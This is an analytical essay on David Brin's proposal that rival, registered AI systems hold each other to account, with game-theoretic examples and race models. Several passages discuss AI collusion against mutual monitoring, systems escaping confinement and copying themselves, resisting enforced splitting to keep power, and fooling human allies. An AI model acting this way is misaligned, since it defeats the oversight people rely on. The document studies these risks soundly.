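# Competition between AI systems as a safeguard: arms races, rules and referees

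## The argument and the terms it uses

Most proposals for keeping powerful artificial intelligence (AI) under control rely on engineers to train it to behave, companies to test it and governments to regulate it. Another proposal is to build many AI systems, keep them separate, and reward each one for exposing the others' misconduct. The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued for this idea for years. In an essay for *Wired* magazine, *Give Every AI a Soul*, he called it reciprocal accountability, by which he means rivals of similar strength holding each other to account. He proposed it again in January 2026, in *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, and two months later he published a book on AI, *AIlien Minds*.

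In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, a post on his blog dated 7 July, Brin (2023) quoted a reader's comment that raised the main worry about the idea. The reader agreed that "reciprocal surveillance and competition among AIs" was the best way to deal with the risks, but saw an AI arms race as a downside. The reader thought laws would have to regulate that race through rules embedded in the AI systems, duties on their owners and handlers, or both. "Competitive games need rules and referees," the reader concluded. Brin replied that he agreed "at all levels".

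The comment claims that rivalry among AI systems reduces the risk from them, that this rivalry may turn into an arms race, and that rules with referees can prevent that. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who expects AI systems to collude (to cooperate at the expense of the people the rivalry was meant to protect) will deny that rivalry reduces risk. Someone else may accept that rival systems would expose each other but doubt that any referee could keep up with them. Brin bases his own optimism on history, counting markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as arenas where competition under rules has worked, "imperfectly but better than any other method".

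### Three contests under one name

The phrase "AI arms race" covers several different contests, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The competitors in this argument are AI agents, which are AI systems that do more than answer questions: they take actions with tools, often over many steps. Two agents might bargain over a price, or one might watch the other for signs of fraud. Each can then push the other to improve, one at hiding and the other at finding what is hidden, or both can just get faster.

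Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, also race each other for customers and investors, and may cut the time they spend on testing before a release. States compete for military and economic advantage. According to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which draws on papers by outside experts, the race between the United States and China is likely to intensify as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) comes within reach. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counts "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He does not include the contest Brin wants to encourage, among the AI systems themselves.

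Competition can exist at one level without existing at another. Two companies may compete for the same customers while the AI agents they sell settle on a high price together. A single company can have copies of its own system check one another without involving a commercial rival. But competition between states can also weaken the government's role as referee between companies. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collected statements in which American politicians and lobbyists cite the contest with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

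### What makes a contest an arms race

In this report, an arms race is a contest in which each side builds up because the other does, so that both spend or risk more and neither becomes safer. Ordinary competition also makes people work harder than they would like, but somebody gains from the work. When two bakers undercut each other, both may earn less, but the neighbourhood gets cheaper bread. Two navies that match each other ship for ship both spend more money and leave the balance of power unchanged.

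The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey as an example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why professionals kept playing without helmets even after a stick had injured one player's brain. In a passage that the teaching site EconPort reproduces, one player said that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that he thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. The economist Robert Frank, quoted by Econlib, explained that a player without a helmet perhaps sees and hears a little better, which helps his team. His opponents then take theirs off too, which cancels the advantage and leaves the players with only the extra risk of injury. Frank wrote in the Taipei Times in 2005 that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots.

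Scholars of war often define an arms race more narrowly. The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength increase their military budgets at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) reports that military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. A state that merely modernises its forces, even with a particular rival in mind, does not meet this definition. Military AI did not meet it in 2021 either. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share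 at roughly 1 percent and described the contest as one over which military can adopt the technology successfully.

This test counts military budgets, so it doesn't apply to a contest between AI systems and is of little use for one between companies. Scharre himself turns to a wider sense of "arms race" used by biologists, which is a runaway escalation of adaptation and counter-adaptation, such as between predator and prey. He applies it to the speed of military decisions. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals feel they must do the same, and all of them may end up with less control over a war and no lasting advantage. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and the others respond. The reader's comment relies on the wider sense of "arms race",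 and the definition above follows it.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" altogether. A race has a finish line, they argue, and AI competition has none. Leads also don't last. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. This is a good argument against treating AI as a race whose winner stays ahead permanently. It is a much weaker argument against calling it an arms race, since an arms race can go on without a finish line. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race could start one, because each country's investment looks like aggression to the other.

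### Where a rule can sit

The comment suggested that a rule could apply inside the AI systems or to their owners. A rule could also apply where the systems interact.

A built-in rule is part of the machine itself, like a speed limiter that prevents a lorry driver from exceeding a set speed. In an AI system, the rule can be built into the training, the code or the design of the chips. Its main attraction is that it works when nobody is watching, but an owner with a good mechanic can remove a limiter, so somebody still has to inspect the lorries. Brin's agreement "at all levels" is puzzling on this point, because he wrote in *Ah, the Unabomber* that efforts to program in "compulsory ethics" will never work. Perhaps he had some narrower kind of law in mind when he answered the reader, but his short reply leaves that open.

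The market, platform or network where AI systems meet can enforce a venue rule. Stock markets have "circuit breakers", which halt trading for a set period if a price moves too quickly. Regulators turned to them because automated trading, which happens in milliseconds, had contributed to sudden crashes. A circuit breaker stops every trader, human or program, and the exchange doesn't need to know who built the program or how it works. A league's helmet rule is also a venue rule. But a venue rule binds only those who use the venue.

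An owner rule puts a legal duty on the company or person that develops or runs an AI system. Similarly, a statute that makes dog owners pay for bites gives them a reason to buy a stronger lead, even though the dog knows nothing of the law. An owner rule works only if someone can trace harm to a particular system and that system to its owner. This is hard when anyone can copy the software, which is one reason Brin wants individuation, a lasting and checkable identity for each AI system.

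Competition is much harder to restrain between states than in financial markets, where, as Scharre points out, a regulator can force cooperative measures on competitors. States have no such authority above them, so they have to create any similar arrangement themselves.

### Why a rule needs a referee

This invented example shows what a referee adds. Two AI developers, North and South, each choose between care (full testing before release) and haste. The table gives each developer's payoff, with North's first. Higher numbers are better.

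| | South takes care | South hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **North takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South takes care, North gets 3 for taking care and 4 for hurrying. If South hurries, North gets 1 for taking care and 2 for hurrying. North therefore gains 1 by hurrying whatever South does, and the same is true for South. So both hurry and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care.

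Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone (here 4), R the reward when both cooperate (3), P the punishment when both defect (2), and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (1). The dilemma requires neither malice nor ignorance, and each developer needs to know only its own payoffs. Formal models of AI races add more players and uncertainties to this basic game.

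Now suppose a law requires care. If nobody checks, every number in the table stays the same and both developers still hurry. So add a fine, F, for haste, and a referee who catches haste with probability p. On average a hasty developer loses p × F, and its payoff drops to 4 − pF against a careful rival or 2 − pF against a hasty one. Care still pays 3 or 1. Care is therefore the better choice when

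3 > 4 − pF and 1 > 2 − pF,

and both of these reduce to the same condition, pF > 1.

If the fine is 2, a referee who catches 25 percent of breaches imposes an average loss of 0.5. Haste then yields 3.5 against 3 for care when the other developer is careful, and 1.5 against 1 when the other is hasty, so both still choose haste. With the same rule and fine, a referee who catches 75 percent imposes an average loss of 1.5. Haste then yields 2.5 against 3, or 0.5 against 1, and both developers switch to care. With a fine of this size, the referee has to catch more than half of all breaches, and below that level the rule doesn't change what the developers choose.

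This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, began from the premise that nobody can take obedience to law for granted. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, wrote that, as a first approximation, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain loss of $100. A weak referee therefore needs a larger fine. In the example, a referee who catches 25 percent would need a fine above 4, which is more than a developer gets even when it hurries and its rival does not, and a company may be unable to pay that. Stigler objected that very heavy penalties also fail to distinguish between offences. If the law executes people for minor assault, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a developer that faces ruin for skipping one safety test risks no greater penalty by skipping them all.

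Referees also punish the innocent, and Stigler notes that this weakens deterrence too. If the referee wrongly fines a careful developer with probability q, the payoff from care is 3 − qF and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 1. Suppose the good referee from before, who catches 75 percent of breaches, also wrongly fines 25 percent of careful developers. With F = 2, the left side is exactly 1, so developers no longer have a reason to prefer care.

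There is a single threshold partly because of the payoffs chosen. Suppose being the only careful developer is worse than assumed, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but an average fine of 1.5 now makes care the better reply to a careful rival (3 against 2.5) and haste the better reply to a hasty one (0.5 against 0). Mutual care and mutual haste can both last, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A rule that keeps a careful industry careful can therefore be too weak to reform a hasty one.

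Adding referees does not automatically raise p. In the 1998–99 season the National Hockey League randomly varied the number of referees from game to game. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little evidence that players committed fewer offences when a second referee was on the ice, probably because the second referee hardly changed the chance of punishment. Levitt concluded only that the experiment was a poor test of deterrence theory, but the result also suggests that the number of overseers can be a poor measure of oversight.

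The rivals might be able to do the job themselves. In the terms of the example, Brin's proposal to reward AI systems for "tattling" on each other is a way to raise p, and collusion between them would lower it again. Repetition may also help. Players who meet repeatedly can respond to haste in one round with haste in the next, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this threat can sustain cooperation without an outside authority. But each side must be able to see what the other did, and there must be a next round in which to respond.

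Relying on an outside referee raises the question of who oversees the referee. A reader commented under Brin's post with output from Pi, a chatbot made by Inflection AI. The output included the same worry about an arms race and, after the reader pressed the point, the question of who would oversee the overseers. Stigler's partial answer was that an enforcement agency needs incentives to do its work well, as well as a mandate, and that most agencies have poor incentives. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases to keep the labels on furs and textiles truthful. Neither figure shows what share of the mislabelled furs the inspectors caught, which is the p that everything in the example depends on.

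## The case for letting AI systems hold each other to account

Brin wants AI systems to police each other because he expects people to become too slow to catch them. His evidence that rivals can police each other comes from the history of human institutions.

In an earlier essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin points out that priests and philosophers preached good behaviour for thousands of years, which may have improved ordinary people a little but did not stop the worst tyrants. In his account, kings and lords were restrained when power was divided among people who had reasons to watch each other. Lawyers attack each other's cases, scientists look for mistakes in each other's results, and opposition parties are glad to publicise ministers' lies. None of this requires good people, because a lawyer who cares only about winning will still expose a lying witness on the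 other side.

Brin argues that an AI system cleverer than its programmers would find a way around the ethics they gave it, as a sharp lawyer gets around a statute. Competition is attractive because it doesn't require good values in either that system or a rival rewarded for exposing it.

Rivals can also improve as fast as the systems they watch, which no government agency can. In the *Wired* essay, Brin doubts that regulation could work on its own, because legislatures need attention and agreement before they act, and any country or company that sees an advantage in staying outside the rules will do so. He adds that under his scheme nobody has to list the forbidden behaviour in advance, since rivals could denounce whatever people turned out to dislike. This would help with unforeseen harms, but somebody must still decide after each accusation whether the behaviour was bad.

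### The three formats Brin rejects

AI systems can only be rivals if they are separate from each other, and Brin complains that almost everyone who writes about AI imagines it in one of three "formats" that rule this out. In the first, a few companies or governments own the systems and control them tightly. In the second, AI spreads through the internet as a shapeless "blob" that copies and divides itself without limit. The third is a single all-powerful machine like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. He compares these formats to feudalism, chaos and despotism, respectively.

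Accountability fails for a different reason in each of these three formats. An owner can order a captive system to keep quiet about what it knows. If AI is a shapeless blob, nobody can tell which part did the damage or which part to penalize. A single dominant system like Skynet has no equal that could report it. So Brin wants a fourth format, in which AI systems are distinct individuals of roughly equal strength.

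Today's leading systems belong to the first format, so under the proposal their owners would give up a good deal of control. Brin treats this as a gain, but it also has a drawback, because an owner's power to correct a system or switch it off is a safeguard. A law that makes owners liable for their systems is also based on the assumption that owners have that power.

### Names, kernels and rewards

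The scheme starts with individuation, which would give each powerful AI system a registered name and an address in the physical world, an idea Brin takes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Without a lasting name, a system that cheated a customer could return the next day under a new one. Brin cites the identity consultant Guy Huntington, who has examined the case of a "MedBot", a diagnostic AI that reads patients' records and may change what it does within seconds. It would have to leave a trail that people or other programs could check. Huntington also considers what registration would mean for a program that makes many copies of itself, some of which serve a larger whole as worker ants serve a nest.

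Huntington thinks a registry could consist of software alone. Brin disagrees, because he thinks someone will eventually forge any code. He considers a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly so that no one can secretly alter it, but worries that a cleverer AI might break the mathematics that secures it. He therefore proposes a "Soul Kernel", a part of the program that must stay in one specific piece of computer memory while the rest can run anywhere. A customer or a rival AI would query the kernel to confirm that a given process belonged to the registered system. Brin compares the kernel to the driving licence in a person's wallet. Weaker systems would not need kernels, but a stronger system with one would have to vouch for them.

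One of his blog readers has asked what individuality means when an AI doesn't run on its own hardware. The licence comparison answers part of this, since a licence isn't the driver either. But a driver can sit in only one car at a time, while a program could run in a thousand places under one licence. The kernel would have to confirm that every one of those processes was really acting for the registered system, and Brin, who notes that he trained as a physicist and not in computing, doesn't explain how. (Other identity schemes for AI agents do without the physical anchor, and they belong with the case for built-in rules.)

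Once AI systems had identities, a system that exposed another's misconduct would earn more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. People, institutions and well-behaved AI systems would refuse to do business with any system that failed the identity check. A system could lose its kernel through a court case, or because the owner of the host computer disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, return in a revised form or operate as an outlaw.

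Brin favors refusing to deal with unregistered systems because this needs no new law and can spread faster than parliaments act. He also thinks it avoids the problem of countries and companies opting out, but that seems too hopeful. If unregistered systems are cheaper, buyers will also be tempted to opt out, since each can save money by quietly breaking the boycott while everyone else maintains it. A boycott can survive some of this, as long as the registered market stays much larger than the black market.

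The last part of the mechanism deals with size. In his July 2023 blog post, Brin suggested that systems that grew large and behaved well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, to keep the competition fair. He called this part potentially "tricky".

The *Wired* essay doesn't specify a procedure for trying an accused AI, on the ground that a human shouldn't pretend to know how to judge such beings. He ends by admitting that he doesn't know whether the plan will work, only that he can think of nothing else that could.

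### What *AIlien Minds* adds

Brin's book of March 2026 offers something like a court. *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (Brin, 2026), published later that month, contains a summary of the book by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Brin judged the summary accurate but thought it covered only about half of his main points. According to the summary, the final chapter proposes "disputation arenas", formal contests that borrow from courtrooms, scientific peer review and markets. In them, opposing sides would test AI systems and proposals for governing AI through structured argument. Brin expects some value from a clear win, a compromise or even a productive stalemate.

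The book also draws on biology to argue for individuation. Living things became individuals when membranes separated them from their surroundings, and Brin argues that ecosystems collapse when a single organism monopolises them. A registered identity would act as an AI system's membrane, letting it build a reputation that would give others a reason to trust or avoid it.

A disputation arena's reliability depends on the evidence the contestants bring to it. In *Friendlier AI through politics*, a LessWrong discussion of an older Brin post, one commenter wished more people shared Brin's thinking about such arenas, but knew of no analysis of when participants would gain by entering evidence selectively or falsely. Human courts limit this problem through cross-examination and the threat of perjury charges. A disputation arena would need equivalents that still worked when the witnesses were cleverer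 than the jury.

Claude's account critiques an earlier review of the book by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and is presented as a modest case of one AI system checking another. It caught a serious omission in that review, which never mentioned individuation. But Claude had also received Brin's annotations on the review, including his complaints, and Brin acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair. The critique is therefore a poor test of whether Claude would have found the faults by itself.

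In a May 2026 update to the book, Brin discussed a product that runs Google's Gemini model on a single server with no outside connection. He objected that restraining or isolating AI systems rewards escape, because if any system gets out and copies itself, later systems will descend from it and not from the obedient ones. The argument is a good warning against relying on confinement alone, but it also applies to his own plan. A system that dropped its registered name and copied itself freely would leave more descendants than one that waited for permission to split. To prevent this, refusal to deal with unregistered systems would have to cut off their resources faster than they could copy themselves.

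To support the book's main point, the same post quotes a passage according to which matching an AI-powered attack requires a defence at the same technical level, so that "Parity itself has become expensive." This supports Brin's view that only AI can keep up with AI, but it also describes two sides spending more and more to stay level, which is close to the definition of an arms race.

### Other versions of the idea

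Others proposed this before Brin. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that follows emerging technologies, traced the idea to *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control one another, much as institutions do. He later described advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised services, with no single system in charge of everything.

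A related argument helped to launch OpenAI. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced the organisation in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether their openly shared research might help a villain. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces their answers. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman reasoned that most people are good and can act together to stop the occasional villain, and he thought that "many, many AIs" would stop bad actors in the same way. His argument differs from Brin's because it relies on the good intentions of most people who would use AI rather than on the ambition of the systems themselves.

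Alexander replied that publishing the research would let the most careless developer in the world set the pace. He also thought the plan suited only a future in which AI improves slowly. In that case, many systems of similar ability will probably exist at the same time and can restrain each other. If AI improves in a sudden jump, the first system to make the jump will have no equals. This objection applies equally to Brin's scheme, which needs rivals of similar strength at every stage, including the first.

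A proposal from 2026 compares mutual surveillance among AI agents to an immune system. Each agent in a large network watches others and is watched in turn. When enough of them flag the same behaviour, the network slows, isolates or shuts down the agent responsible. Because the protection comes from the number of watchers, none has to be cleverer than the agent it watches. If each watcher misses half of all misconduct, five who judge independently will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But this improvement depends on the watchers being different, since five copies of one model with the same blind spot would still miss half.

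### When reporting pays

Brin's scheme relies on AI systems having an incentive to report each other. A simple calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows when they would.

Suppose one AI system sees another defraud a customer. If it reports the fraud, a judge accepts the report with probability p and pays a reward, R. If it says nothing, it also gains something, perhaps a share of the proceeds or a promise of silence in return. The system does better by reporting when

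p × R > the value of silence.

If the reward is 10 and silence is worth 8, a witness gains by reporting only when the judge accepts more than 80 percent of true reports. At 60 percent, reporting is worth 6 on average, so the witness keeps quiet. At 90 percent it is worth 9, and the witness reports. Brin's scheme therefore depends on a judge who recognises the truth most of the time, a part the *Wired* essay leaves open.

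A larger reward encourages honest reports, but it also encourages false ones. If R rises to 15, an honest report is worth 9 on average, more than silence, even with the judge who accepts 60 percent of true reports. If this judge also accepts 20 percent of false accusations, an AI system that invents a fraud gains 3 on average. To remove that gain, the judge must impose a penalty of 3.75 for each rejected accusation, since an 80 percent chance of losing 3.75 cancels the 3. Honest witnesses face the same penalty in the 40 percent of cases where the judge wrongly rejects their reports. This lowers the average value of an honest report by 1.5, to 7.5, which is again less than silence. The reward would have to rise above 16, with the penalty rising alongside it, for honest reporting to be worth more than silence.

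Brin's case improves when there are many witnesses, because silence is valuable only if everyone else stays silent too. Suppose four other AI systems saw the same fraud and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. All four stay silent about 41 percent of the time, so the value of silence falls from 8 to about 3.3. Reporting is then worthwhile even with the weaker judge and the original reward of 10. This is the best argument for having many rivals, but it again depends on their acting separately. Brin's web page for the book complains of AI systems that "collude and manipulate for advantage". This report later discusses how often they do so in experiments.

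### When the prize is computing power

A reward of memory or processing power, unlike money sitting in a bank, makes the winner more capable and so more likely to win again. Suppose two AI systems start with equal computing power, and one wins every round, growing by 10 percent each time, while the other stays the same. After 20 rounds, the winner has about 6.7 times as much computing power as its rival. Systems that expect this have a strong reason to put everything into winning early. The reward meant to keep them honest would then encourage the arms race that the rules were supposed to prevent.

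Brin's answer is to split AI systems. For example, the rules could split a system in two whenever it reaches two units, and the parts could keep growing at the same rate.

| Round | Winner's size without splitting | Winner's size with splitting | Share of all computing power held by the winner and its offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | one system of 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 | 2.1 | two systems of 1.1 | 68% |
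| 15 | 4.2 | four systems of 1.0 | 81% |
| 20 | 6.7 | four systems of 1.7 | 87% |

Splitting keeps individual systems at a similar size. After 20 rounds, the largest is 1.7 times the size of the original rival, compared with 6.7 times without splitting. But the winner's family holds 87 percent of the computing power whether or not it splits. This may not matter if the offspring compete with each other as hard as they compete with outsiders, but if they share goals and protect each other, splitting changes little except the number of registered systems.

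Brin writes that AI systems could be split by "meiosis or mitosis", two kinds of cell division. Mitosis produces two genetically identical cells, so AI systems split this way would be copies with the same loyalties and blind spots. Meiosis shuffles and halves the genes, so offspring combine material from two parents. An AI equivalent would probably create better rivals, though it isn't clear how anyone would mix two trained models and keep the abilities of both.

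Someone also has to enforce the split. Brin presents it as a reward, which it would be if the system's goal was to have offspring. But a system trying to keep its own power would lose by splitting, and the systems with the most to lose would be the best able to resist. In the example, the referee needs to act by round 8, when the winner is about twice its rival's size. Rewarding systems with something that doesn't accumulate, such as processing time that expires after each round, would slow the growth but probably also make the reward less attractive.

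### Where people stand among stronger minds

Even if powerful AI systems do keep each other honest, people may not benefit. One critic has compared people in this situation to orangutans, which live alongside a species with courts, markets and elections. Those institutions do a fair amount to protect humans from each other but much less for orangutans, which can't bring a case, sign a contract or vote, and which lose their forests to people who may be dealing honestly with other people.

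One reply is that AI systems that outdid people at everything might still gain by trading with them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But this theory, from the economics of trade, shows only that some trade can benefit both sides. The weaker side may not earn enough to live on, and the theory doesn't cover cases where the stronger side can simply take what it wants. People also make bad bargains, and a far cleverer trading partner could offer them many.

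The comparison also makes refusal to deal a weaker sanction. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to the book *Gaming the Future*, which praised the refusal to hire people who break contracts as a powerful "cultural technology". The post doubts that AI systems would fear this from humans for long. It argues that AI systems that became general-purpose agents would stop relying on human employers, much as modern people rarely worry about being rejected by foragers. In Brin's scheme, AI systems also refuse to deal with each other, so the sanction could still work after they stopped needing human customers. But it would then punish whatever AI systems found objectionable, which might not include harm to people.

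Brin saw this problem before he wrote the *Wired* essay. In his earlier essay, he suggested that competing AI systems would want human allies, because even slow and dull partners might give one rival the advantage over another. He conceded that clever systems would sometimes fool their human allies, and that it would be up to other AI systems to warn those people. He admitted that this sounded "iffy" and asked what other leverage people would have.

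People's leverage depends on how evenly matched the AI systems are. Suppose one system has a strength of 100, another has 98, and people can add 3 to either side. People then decide the outcome, so both systems have reason to seek their support. If the stronger system wins a single reward that raises its strength by 10 percent, the gap grows to 12 and the human contribution no longer matters. Human influence and mutual checking therefore both depend on close rivalry between AI systems, which rewards of computing power erode.

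The Foresight Institute's post responds to a different objection, from the writer Michael Anissimov, that Brin was treating AI systems too much like people. Anissimov argued that an AI invited to join a society might not care, because the human wish to belong came from millions of years of evolution in groups. The post replies that gratitude is unnecessary, because the benefits of belonging to civilisation are so great that joining would be an AI system's only rational choice. That is a fair answer while the system depends on others for chips, electricity and customers, but a much weaker one if it could take those things or make them for itself.

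### How well human checks work

Brin's argument also depends on how well checks and balances have worked among humans. One commenter in *Friendlier AI through politics* thought that Americans in particular revere democracy too much to have examined where it fails. The same commenter noted that their government had settled into two parties, and wanted more than two AIs. The number matters in the reporting example because, with only two systems, nobody but the witness can report a fraud, so silence keeps its full value of 8 and the weaker judge gets no reports. Brin himself writes that cheaters constantly threaten to corrupt the human arenas. He makes the more modest and defensible claim that these arenas have done better than anything else.

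Human rivals also compete under a ban on violence that was already in place. Brin had pictured great minds contending "politely, and under civil rules". Another commenter replied that AI systems that refrain from using force on each other are already quite safe, and that building them that way is the hard part. Brin expects sufficiently clever systems to choose such rules once they have thought through the prisoner's dilemma. But a cleverer player, though it sees the benefit of mutual restraint more clearly, still has the same reason to cheat unless something outside the game changes the payoffs.

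Human contests usually have a referee who can overrule any contestant. Courts have judges, leagues have officials who can suspend players, and competition authorities can break up a company that has taken over its rivals. Their power comes from the state or league behind them, and even a brilliant lawyer can't overpower the police who enforce a ruling. If Brin is right that people will be too slow to judge disputes among advanced AI systems, the judge would also have to be an AI system. It would need enough power to enforce its rulings, and rivals to hold it to account.

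## The case that competition itself creates the danger

Brin's scheme needs AI systems of similar strength, so that each can hold the others to account. But if their developers are racing each other, similar strength may be the most dangerous condition, because no developer can slow down without losing. Some critics of competition worry that developers will skip precautions to win, and others worry about the kind of AI system that competition favours.

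### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

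A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. So the laggard stays behind as long as

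s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing the race, so its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is still 80 percent. The leader can't improve on this by being more careful. If it raised its safety to 0.3, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2. That would be worth more to the laggard than the 0.15 it would get from staying behind, so it would overtake the leader, and the winner would be no safer than before.

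When the teams are exactly level, neither has a lead, and safety is zero if there is any enmity between them. Of the model's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with Brin's argument.

Ajeya Cotra discusses the same difficulty on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She agrees with Brin that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She also worries that one company could pull far ahead. The top few are within months of each other, but that gap will matter much more if AI systems greatly speed up AI research. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less slack for making AI systems safe. In the model, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 at full enmity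 also cuts the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.1.

But a lead only gives a company the chance to be careful. In the model, the leading company spends its whole lead on safety because a disaster would wipe out everything it hoped to gain. A real company might spend the same months on new products, or underestimate the danger. One of the alternatives Cotra prefers is to make companies sell any AI system they use internally. Outsiders could then defend themselves with the best available system even if only one company could build it.

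### More rivals and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three kinds of race that differ in what teams know about capabilities. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with enmity 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

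| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams and more knowledge of capabilities both make these races more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks, so a very reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the second-best team is close behind, even if both are strong.

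Adding teams or making capabilities public does not always raise the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Lower enmity can also make it safer for capabilities to be public. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public.

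The general warning still counts against mutual surveillance, since rivals who watch each other closely will learn how close the race is. But the warning applies to developers, and the model contains no AI agents, so it doesn't show that having one agent check another is dangerous, unless the agents also tell their owners what the other side can do.

### What changes when luck matters

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with a score that is again capability minus safety. The chance that a state wins depends on how far its score exceeds its rival's:

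chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)).

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". If a state is ahead by 0.1, it wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, about 73 percent when m is 10, and almost always when m is 100. As m grows without limit, the game turns into the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Luck matters most for evenly matched rivals. Suppose two states have the same capability and both choose safety s. If one of them cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe. The gain and the cost balance when

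(m/4) × es = 1/2, or s = 2/(em), again with a ceiling of 1.

At full enmity, equal rivals take every precaution if m is 2 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.4 when m is 5 and 0.1 when m is 20. So the result that equal rivals take no precautions depends on assuming that the slightest lead settles the race.

The same assumption largely explains why the two papers differ on openness. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, and the second is stronger when it doesn't. In both papers, states would be safest not knowing even their own capability, but no real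 developer can arrange that. Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two states, so their result doesn't weaken the warning about extra teams.

The paper illustrates both effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, quickly built more of its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, the United States knew that a close rival had moved ahead, and it rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases help to explain the model but are weak evidence for it, since there is only one case for each combination of knowledge and gap. The missile case is also partly a contest over numbers of weapons, which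 the paper distinguishes from a race for new technology.

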